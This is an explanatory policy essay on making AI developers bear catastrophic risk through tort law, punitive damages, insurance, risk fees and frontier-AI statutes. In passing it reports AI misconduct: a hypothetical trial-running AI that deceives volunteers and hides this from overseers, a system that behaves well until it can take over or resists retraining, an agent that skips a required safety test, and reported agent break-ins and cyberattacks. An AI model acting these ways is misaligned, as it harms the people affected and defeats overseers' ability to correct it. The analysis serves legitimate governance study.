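People hurt in an AI disaster could not enforce the promises in OpenAI's or Anthropic's charters, but they could sue under tort law. Tort law covers civil wrongs other than broken contracts, and in the United States state judges have largely developed it case by case. The prospect of being sued might make a company more careful. But ordinary damages do little to deter harms far larger than a company could pay for, and they do nothing to deter extinction.

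### What the victims would have to prove

Suppose the developer whose AI agent skipped the virus test releases its model, and someone uses it to make a virus that kills 300 people. The victims' families would probably sue for negligence. They would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the deaths, and that this kind of harm was foreseeable.

The skipped test would make the first point fairly easy to prove, since the developer broke its own rule. Causation would be harder. The developer could argue that the model might have passed the test, or that the killer would have got the same help from a rival's model. On foreseeability, the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that courts require only the general type of harm to be foreseeable, but have a lot of room to decide how broadly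 to define that type.

If the developer had run all forty tests and the model had passed, the families would have to name some other reasonable precaution that would have saved the victims. There may be none if nobody knows how to make such a model safe. Courts would not usually count holding the model back as a reasonable precaution. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that when a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He thinks a developer that did all the standard checks would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

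Product liability would not help much. Victims of a badly designed product must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which raises the same difficulty.

Under strict liability, the families would not need to prove fault, though they would still have to prove causation. US courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that are uncommon and remain risky even when people take care. Weil told AXRP that courts could reasonably treat the training and release of some AI systems as abnormally dangerous, but probably won't unless someone persuades them of the danger.

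Shavell found that negligence gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, but he assumed that courts know what proper care is. If courts know only what companies usually do, a company can meet the standard by following common practice, and it gains nothing by inventing a better precaution. Under strict liability it would gain, because it pays less whenever it causes less harm.

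Even when a lawsuit succeeds, the damages don't cover the full loss from a death. In almost every state, relatives can recover what they lost when someone died, and the estate can recover for the victim's suffering and lost wages before death, but nobody can recover what the life was worth to the person who lost it. Weil observes that a court applying these rules literally would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero.

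### Charging for a disaster that nearly happened

In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that it favoured "holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Weil objects that this can't deter a company from causing a catastrophe it could never pay for. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish or deter. If an AI system caused a small harm in a way that suggested it could easily have caused an enormous one, the court would make the company pay for the risk of the enormous harm as well.

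His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining and hides this from its overseers. Some of the volunteers become seriously ill and sue. The system happens to reveal its willingness to deceive people while the stakes are fairly low, but the company could not have been confident that this would happen when it released it.

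Suppose that releasing a system carries two risks:

| | Chance | Harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident the company can pay for | 1% | $100 million | $1 million |
| Uninsurable catastrophe | 0.001% | $10 trillion | $100 million |

Ordinary damages make the company expect to pay $1 million for the accident, but only a small part of the expected harm from the catastrophe. Weil wants it to expect to pay the other $100 million too. It can pay only when an accident brings it to court, which happens 1% of the time, so each such case must carry an extra

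$100 million ÷ 1% = $10 billion

A company worth $100 billion could pay this. It would then have a reason to buy any precaution that removed the catastrophic risk for less than $100 million.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines 100 trial participants who each suffer $100,000 of harm from a system that had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. He shares the $2 billion of expected harm among them, so each receives an extra $20 million. Because he does not divide the expected harm by the chance of such a case arising, the company is charged for the whole risk only if the case was certain to arise. If the chance was 1%, the company would expect to pay $20 million for a $2 billion risk, and the correct extra award would total $200 billion.

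A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil answers that anyone who tries to control AI risk needs such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen the system fail. He told AXRP that large errors by juries are acceptable as long as they are not biased in one direction. But bankruptcy limits how much a company pays when awards are very high. If one jury in twenty awarded $200 billion and the others awarded nothing, the average award would be the correct $10 billion, but a company worth $100 billion would pay only $5 billion on average.

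### The constitutional limit

US courts normally award punitive damages only against a defendant who acted with malice or recklessness. A developer that released an unpredictable model after careful testing may have acted with neither. State legislatures could drop this requirement, but the Constitution's guarantee of due process would still apply, and the Supreme Court has used it to limit the size of awards.

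In 2003 the Court struck down $145 million in punitive damages against an insurance company that had done $1 million of harm, and indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be valid. The punitive damages in the example are a hundred times the ordinary ones. If a court cut them to nine times, or $900 million, the company in the example would expect to pay $9 million for a $100 million risk. In 2007 the Court added that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit, who would include nearly everyone killed in a catastrophe.

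A 1993 case helps Weil. The Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million on top of only $19,000 in compensation, partly because the company's scheme could have caused a much larger loss. But that potential loss was a few million dollars, and judges may be unwilling to extend the reasoning to trillions. Weil also suggests that a statute announcing the rule in advance might satisfy the Court's concern that companies have fair notice of a penalty. Legislatures are unlikely to pass one soon, though, and Weil concedes that when they change the law on lawsuits, they almost always make it harder to sue.

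### Disasters without warnings

Weil accepts that his scheme would fail if small accidents were too rare. In the example, there are 1,000 accidents per catastrophe, so the damages for each have to cover a thousandth of the $10 trillion, or $10 billion. With only ten accidents per catastrophe, the damages for each would have to cover $1 trillion, which would bankrupt almost any company. The most dangerous systems might also give the least warning, because a system that could eventually take over has a reason to behave well until it can succeed.

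Weil replies that even a dangerous system may reveal itself early. It may care only about a narrow goal, like finishing the trial, and not about being found out afterwards. Or it may try to seize power too soon because it expects its developers to retrain it. He adds that a company need only expect that it might have an accident to be deterred. But he does not know how common such near misses will be, and if they proved unlikely, he would consider requiring approval before release.

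A company could also prevent the small accidents and leave the large risk alone. It might train its system never to deceive trial volunteers, for instance, without making it any more honest elsewhere. Weil acknowledged this danger in replying to readers of his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. His remedy is part of the formula that Weil (2024) gives in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

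S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff, and N is the expected uninsurable harm. CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total expected harm of the kind the company can pay for. EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. It would be 1 if measures that halved the injury also halved the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only a tenth. EA is the average of EP over all the harms the company can pay for. The largest awards would therefore go to victims of accidents that a company could best prevent by making its system safer in general.

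The formula also removes much of the reward for hiding symptoms. If the company in the example halved the chance of the small accident but left the catastrophic risk unchanged, CT would halve and the charge in each case would double to $20 billion, so the company would still expect to pay $100 million in punitive damages. For this to work, courts must base CT on the harm expected beforehand. Weil suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did, which is easier to measure but again leaves out the division by the accident's probability.

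A further gap is that Weil's reply deals with a company that suppresses some of its warnings, but not with one that suppresses nearly all of them. Once the chance of a small accident falls to 0.1%, the charge for each one reaches $100 billion, which is all the company has. Reducing that chance further lowers the company's expected bill, even if the catastrophe is as likely as before, and a company that eliminated small accidents altogether would pay nothing.

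### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer could release a model only if it found an affordable policy or raised enough capital to cover itself. This would help with companies that honestly underestimate the danger, because the insurer would make its own estimate and base the premium on it from the start.

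However, private insurers can't cover the largest harms. Cristian Trout, a researcher at a company that insures AI risks, estimates from the largest existing policies that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025).

In the example, the expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million, but a fair premium for $20 billion of cover against it would be $200,000. Firms would pay far more if their insurance also covered punitive damages. Insurers can cover the extra $10 billion charge, and a fair premium against a 1% chance of having to pay it would be $100 million. But some states, including California and New York, do not let companies insure against punitive damages, so legislators would have to change that rule too.

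Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout's review of earlier research suggests that the effect depends on the kind of risk. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made firms more careless, while cover for rare disasters such as oil spills seems to have reduced harm. Insurers work hardest to prevent losses that could bankrupt them, but their existing policies exclude many catastrophes. Trout therefore favours compulsory cover for catastrophes alone, preferably from a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. He would not let a developer meet the requirement by buying cover from its own subsidiary.

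Insurers have little data on AI disasters, but they have priced new dangers before. In the 1970s they estimated that a serious nuclear accident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, as Trout (2026) recounts in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. Their estimate proved roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one every 20,000 years.

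Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom Trout is answering, doubt that insurers will price AI risks in ways that make companies safer. Experience with hacking insurance gives their view some support. After some breaches, insurers supplied lawyers who, to avoid creating evidence of negligence, stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company. The insurers faced smaller claims, but the company learned less about how to prevent the next breach. Strict liability would weaken the motive to withhold findings, since victims would no longer need to prove negligence.

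### What forced cover did in Texas

An oil driller can avoid the cost of plugging its old wells by going bankrupt, leaving the state to plug them or let them leak. In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring drillers to buy cover for damage they could not pay for themselves, usually through a bond, which is a third party's promise to pay if the driller does not. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price depended on a driller's finances and safety record.

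The economist Judson Boomhower studied the rule's effects in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019). His study relied on the timing of the rule, which applied to each firm from the month it renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned these months, and firms with different months were similar in size. If a firm's output changed just as the rule began to apply to it, the bond was the likely reason.

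Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* shows that 28% of the smallest fifth of firms left the industry in the year the rule took effect, compared with 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. Output from the smallest four-fifths of firms fell by about 5% when the bond began to apply to them, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Firms leaving the industry abandoned a total of about 16 unplugged wells a month before the change and about three a month after it.

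Violations of water-protection rules also fell among small drillers but not among large ones. This comparison is weaker than the one based on renewal months because other changes over the same years could have contributed to the fall. Most such changes, however, would have affected large drillers too.

Boomhower's study is the best evidence here that compulsory cover changes how firms behave. But the firms in it were very small (four-fifths earned less than about $1 million a year), and insurers could easily cover the wells they left behind. A frontier developer is far richer than any of them, but no insurer could cover the worst harm it might do.

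Firms may also pass a danger on to someone with less to lose. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of transfers of US oil and gas wells between 1992 and 2023. Low-earning wells tended to go to low-earning firms, and owners were less likely to plug a well after it had changed hands. So an insurance rule for AI would have to apply to whoever ends up controlling the model.

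### Insuring research on dangerous pathogens

Some researchers have proposed requiring laboratories to insure experiments that could make a virus more dangerous. A laboratory that could not afford the premium would have to make the work safer, find a funder willing to pay, or stop. Weil told AXRP that he would not mind if the cost ended some of this research, because work that can't justify its premium is probably not worth the risk.

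The effect would depend on how much cover the law required. An experiment with a one-in-100,000 chance of starting a $10 trillion pandemic causes an expected $100 million of harm, which is more than almost any research grant. But a policy that paid out at most $10 billion would cost about $100,000 at a fair price, and many laboratories could afford that. Victims would also have to prove where the virus came from, and the unresolved argument over the origin of Covid-19 shows how hard that can be. Governments run some of the laboratories and often can't be sued.

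### The state as insurer of last resort

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge developers for the risks that private insurers can't take. Before training a large model, each developer would pay a fee based on the disasters the model might cause, which is $100 million in the paper's example. The developer would owe the fee whether or not anything went wrong, so the scheme would not need a near miss or a jury verdict to take effect. For the risk of extinction, the fee would work as a tax on risk rather than as insurance.

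The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers, with a method called the Bayesian truth serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, an expert who thinks most of the others are honest will earn the most by being honest too. Developers would still want to understate the danger to lower their own fees, so the government could ignore a company's answers when it set that company's fee. The company might then exaggerate the danger from its rivals, so Trout relies on independent experts to outnumber the developers by a wide margin.

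The fees would help pay for safety research, and the government would contribute more to projects that several developers supported. Under the formula Trout recommends, if four companies each gave $1 million to a project, the government would raise the total to $16 million, but it would add nothing if one company gave $4 million alone.

Trout thinks this would work better than near-miss damages because courts' estimates would be erratic, and companies might find it safer to invest in lawyers than in precautions. Weil has a good objection to taxes on AI in general. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, so a careful company could pay as much as a careless one. The survey method may also get experts to answer honestly, but it can't make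 them well informed.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman would instead make the other frontier developers pay whatever the company at fault could not. Each would pay a share based on how risky it was, judged by measures such as its computing power and AI revenue. The company at fault would normally have to use up its own money first, so that it could not rely on the others. Friedman calls this shared residual liability and expects it to give developers a reason to inspect one another and share safety tools.

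In the earlier example of a $5 billion test that halves a 1% chance of $10 trillion in harm, suppose there are five developers worth $100 billion each. The test saves the developer that runs it $0.5 billion in expected losses, and would now save the other four $2 billion between them. These savings total only $2.5 billion, so the five would not pay for the test even together. If one of them were worth $3 trillion, the test could save that company up to $15 billion, and it would have good reason to insist on the test or pay for it.

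The scheme would therefore work mainly by making the richest companies police the others. They would need access to their rivals' secrets to do this well, and they could use safety as an excuse to hold back a competitor. Such cooperation might also break antitrust law, so Friedman suggests exempting it in the statute.

### The nuclear pool

The US nuclear industry already shares liability in a similar way. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when electricity companies were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* give the current sums:

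| Source of payment | Amount available |
|---|---|
| The plant's own insurance | $500 million |
| 95 reactors, up to about $158 million each | About $15 billion |
| A 5% surcharge on the reactors' payments | About $0.75 billion |
| Total | About $16.3 billion |

Owners pay into the shared layer only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so victims could wait nearly seven years for the full amount. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything above the total. No accident has used the shared layer. The worst, at Three Mile Island, cost the insurers about $71 million. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public, and the Congressional Research Service calculates that the liability limit for a similar accident at three US reactors would be $47.8 billion.

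The pool gives operators little reason to be careful, because owners pay the same amount per reactor after an accident, however well they run their plants. The plant's own insurance is better designed, because American Nuclear Insurers, which provides it, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and charges safer ones less. But the average premium for a site with one reactor is only about $1.1 million a year, so even a large discount is small for the owner of a nuclear plant.

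Peer inspection came later, after Three Mile Island, when the operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams, including staff from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant, and a bad grade can raise the owner's property insurance premium. The operators had realised that one more bad accident anywhere could shut down the whole industry, which probably worried them more than their payments to the pool.

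Serious safety incidents at US plants have since fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But he does not separate their influence from that of government regulators, who became much stricter after the accident, or from that of the operators' own inspections. The inspections probably improved safety, but the pool itself seems mainly to have capped liability and ensured that victims of a moderate accident would be paid.

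Weil rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so they can prevent accidents with rules and use liability to compensate victims. Nobody yet knows which rules would make a very capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear the cost of the worst outcomes to give them a reason to find out.

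## Duties set in advance by statute and regulators

A law that requires a precaution applies whether or not an accident follows, so it can bind a company that could never pay for the disaster it might cause. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that such laws work better than lawsuits when firms can't pay for the harm or victims may never manage to sue, but worse when firms understand their own risks much better than regulators do. Lawsuits also cost less to administer, because courts act only after somebody is hurt. Frontier developers could cause far more harm than they could pay for, but they also know much more about their models than any official does, so regulation and lawsuits both have a serious weakness here.

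A penalty can deter a firm from breaking a safety law even if it is much smaller than the harm. In the earlier example, $5 billion of testing would prevent $50 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $0.5 billion. If a law required the testing, the firm would do it as long as the expected penalty for skipping it was more than $4.5 billion. If regulators caught half of all violations, a fine of a little over $9 billion would be enough, and the firm could pay that.

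But the regulator has to know what to require. Suppose a law made developers spend $5 billion testing each of ten models, and only one was as dangerous as the model in the example. The tests would cost $50 billion and prevent $50 billion of expected harm, so society would gain nothing, and it would be worse off if they were the wrong tests.

An analysis written for the California Legislature records the objection that evidence on AI risk is still too limited to justify rules, and that premature rules could stifle innovation. The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats the timing as a dilemma, because early measures may prove unnecessary but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared.

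### Promises, standards and permission

Legislators who don't know what to require can make each developer write its own safety rules, publish them and follow them. The developer whose AI agent skipped the virus test would have broken such a law because it had promised forty tests in its rules, but not if it had promised only the other thirty-nine. Such a law therefore gives developers some reason to promise less, although customers, staff and journalists can read the promises and complain.

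Under a set standard, the law rather than the developer would specify the virus test and the result every model must achieve. But each developer would still judge whether its model had passed, and the regulator might learn of a mistake only after the release. Developers might also train their models to do well on the specified test without making them safer in other ways.

If the law requires permission to release a model, the developer first has to convince the regulator that it is safe. An official could ask for the records of the virus test and notice that six days of computing were missing. If doubts remain, they count against the developer. On the night before the Challenger launch, the engineers who wanted to wait were instead expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

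### What a nuclear licence takes

A company that wants to run a power reactor in the United States must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a detailed analysis of how the plant would behave in accidents such as a burst cooling pipe. The commission's staff question the analysis, and a separate committee of experts reviews it. Members of the public can ask for a hearing. The plant must pass inspections and tests before it starts up, and inspectors stay on site while it runs. The commission can order it to shut down at any time.

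All this is slow and expensive. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its first design for review, and the application was about 12,000 pages long. The commission's technical review took more than three years, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before a review of that length ended.

Regulators could license AI without being able to predict how a model would fail. The best argument against licensing is that nobody can calculate what a model will do in a situation it has never met, whereas reactor engineers can calculate how hot the fuel will get if a pump stops. But the officials who licensed the first commercial reactors had no reliable estimate of how often a serious accident would happen, so they required several barriers between the fuel and the public. When part of the core melted at Three Mile Island, the containment building kept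 in nearly all the radioactivity. An AI regulator could similarly require isolated test systems and gradual releases, though these would be less dependable than a containment building, since a capable model may find a way through them.

### California, New York and Illinois

California chose to rely on developers' published promises after a stricter bill failed. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that the legislature passed the stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom signed its milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, SB 53 sets no particular standards and only requires developers to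 explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they use, and how they manage the risks of using models internally. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Roughly every three months, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

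The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. This threshold is far below extinction, so the duty covers dangers that people can recognise and study. But the definition requires a single incident, so it leaves out the slow and indirect paths to disaster that Liu, Lauta and Maas describe.

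SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Many near misses don't count as critical safety incidents. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. If a model deceives its developer to get around its controls, that can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July.

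SB 53 does deal with one problem that AI agents create. The developer with the skipped test could argue that its report to the regulator was an honest mistake, since the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. But failing to follow its own framework is a separate violation, and the state doesn't have to prove that any employee knew. However, a developer can rewrite a framework it finds inconvenient. It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change.

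Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026. It is weaker than the original, because it adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer now risks at most $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million each time after that. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and large developers will pay fees to fund the oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), which California's emergency office mostly cannot do. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new office and the attorney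 general will share enforcement.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, whose definitions and thresholds closely match those of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, as the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains. The law's main addition is a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. A draft of California's SB 53 that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed would also have required audits, starting in 2030 to give the new profession of AI auditors time to grow, but the final law left them out.

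### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer models in the EU, wherever they are based. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's figure.

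Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this. A developer that signs the code must look at four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance what level of risk it would accept, and may go ahead with a model only if the risk is within that level. The developer therefore sets much of its own standard, but has to justify it to the EU's AI Office. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

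The four laws compare as follows:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025 for these models, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California | Developers of models with systemic risk |
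| Harm covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Close to California's | Close to California's | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general | European Commission |
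| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Members of the public can't sue under the New York or Illinois law. In California, only the attorney general can seek the fines, though the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that employees there can sue over retaliation for reporting a danger.

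Outsiders can't easily judge how strictly California enforces SB 53. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records act, and officials don't have to publish even an anonymised summary until 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over its agents' alleged cyberattacks shows that the state is willing to take a frontier developer to court, but it could recover at most $1 million for any violation of SB 53.

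### Fines, publicity and shutdowns

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. A $1 million fine is about 0.006% of that, or about eight minutes of revenue. The firm in the example would need to face an expected penalty of $4.5 billion, or 4,500 such fines, for its testing to be worthwhile. A prosecutor might be able to count one careless release as several violations, but not thousands.

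The European maximum, by contrast, is 3% of a year's revenue, which would be about $2 billion for a company that earned $17 billion every quarter. That would pay for many precautions, but even if the fine were certain, it would be less than half of the $4.5 billion.

American legislators may be relying more on publicity than on fines. Some evidence suggests that publicity hurts companies. In 1989 the US government first published how much toxic waste individual factories released, and James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that listed companies lost an average of $4.1 million in market value that day. This is a small sum for a frontier developer, although a company that markets itself as careful could lose more from a broken promise. Publicity also does little about incidents that the state keeps secret. California may have good reason to keep them secret, because people report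 mistakes more readily when the report won't embarrass them, as US pilots do under NASA's scheme.

An order to stop work can cost a company far more than a fine. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. It later fined Philadelphia Electric, the co-owner that ran the plant, $1.25 million. But the plant stayed shut for about two years, and the company paid its co-owners about $131 million to settle their claims over the shutdown. If a model brought in half of Anthropic's revenue and a regulator blocked it for three months, the company would lose $8.5 billion in sales, or 8,500 times California's maximum fine.

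The European Commission can already restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the EU market. The three state laws include no licence that a regulator could revoke. The power to withdraw a model deters companies only if they expect the government to use it, and a government may hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals, banks and its own agencies depend on. Refusing a new model that nobody uses yet is easier, which is an advantage of requiring permission before release.

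A regulator's threat also deters a company only if the company expects to have an accident or get caught. Boeing knew that regulators could ground its planes, but that threat did not make the 737 MAX safe. After two crashes, regulators grounded the plane for about 20 months, and Boeing put the cost at more than $18 billion. A company that thinks its product is safe has little fear of losing permission to sell it, so a licensing regulator has to form its own view of the danger.

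### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

No federal law sets comparable duties for frontier developers. Instead, on September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The main advantage of a voluntary scheme is speed, and these dates are much earlier than Illinois's 2028 deadline for audits. The White House can publicly criticize a company that misses a deadline, but it can't fine the company under the accord.

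Members of Congress have proposed binding rules. A July bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). That draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

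By December there were three more detailed proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in when the government has to act:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official.
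- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers. It would let the government block a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

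Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would regulate companies' work before release most extensively. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs's office also promises civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Maloy is the only Republican behind any of the three proposals, and Congress has passed none of them.

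None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the original FRONTIER Act in July aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, still wants a single federal law, arguing that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating. For frontier AI the cost looks small so far, because the three state laws share a template and a company can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest. The cost would grow if more states passed conflicting laws.

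Amodei wants federal legislation to include at least required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the general pace of frontier development. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei also thinks that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees on both points, though he would let federal law override state law on everyday matters such as deepfakes.

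The state laws already require risk assessments, and Illinois will require audits. A speed limit would go much further and, like Felstead's proposed statute, would avoid the antitrust problem. Amodei has a commercial interest in some of this, since Anthropic has already let in embedded evaluators and a law requiring them would cost its rivals more. That is a reason for legislators to seek advice from others too, though it is not much of an argument against the proposal.

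### Capture, flight and delay

Regulators can come to serve the companies they oversee, a problem that economists call capture. This can happen without bribery, because officials need information that only the companies have and may hope to work for one later. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing employees, and its officials did not fully understand the flight-control software involved in both accidents. An AI regulator would probably be even more dependent on companies, because so few people understand frontier models and the companies pay them so well. New York's fees could help its new office hire some of these people, but they could also give the companies influence over the office if the companies can affect the size of its budget.

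Capture weakens a rule but doesn't always make it worthless. Air travel, for example, became very safe under the same agency. But a captured licensing system can also do harm by approving established companies' models and keeping newcomers out. Laws based on published promises carry less of this danger because officials have less to decide, although lobbying can still weaken them before they pass.

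Companies can also avoid safety rules by moving to places with looser ones. In December 2016, California cancelled the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company had no permit for them. This kept the cars off California's roads, but Uber trucked them to Arizona, where the rules were looser and the governor welcomed them. In March 2018, one of the cars killed a pedestrian there.

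An AI company can't easily move its staff and data centres, and moving wouldn't help it escape a law that applied wherever its customers were. The EU can fine an American developer that sells to Europeans, and California can regulate a company that trains its models in Texas. A rule tied to sales does less to control a model that a company uses only internally, or one that a foreign rival trains for its own government. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety for this reason, while keeping its controls on chip exports.

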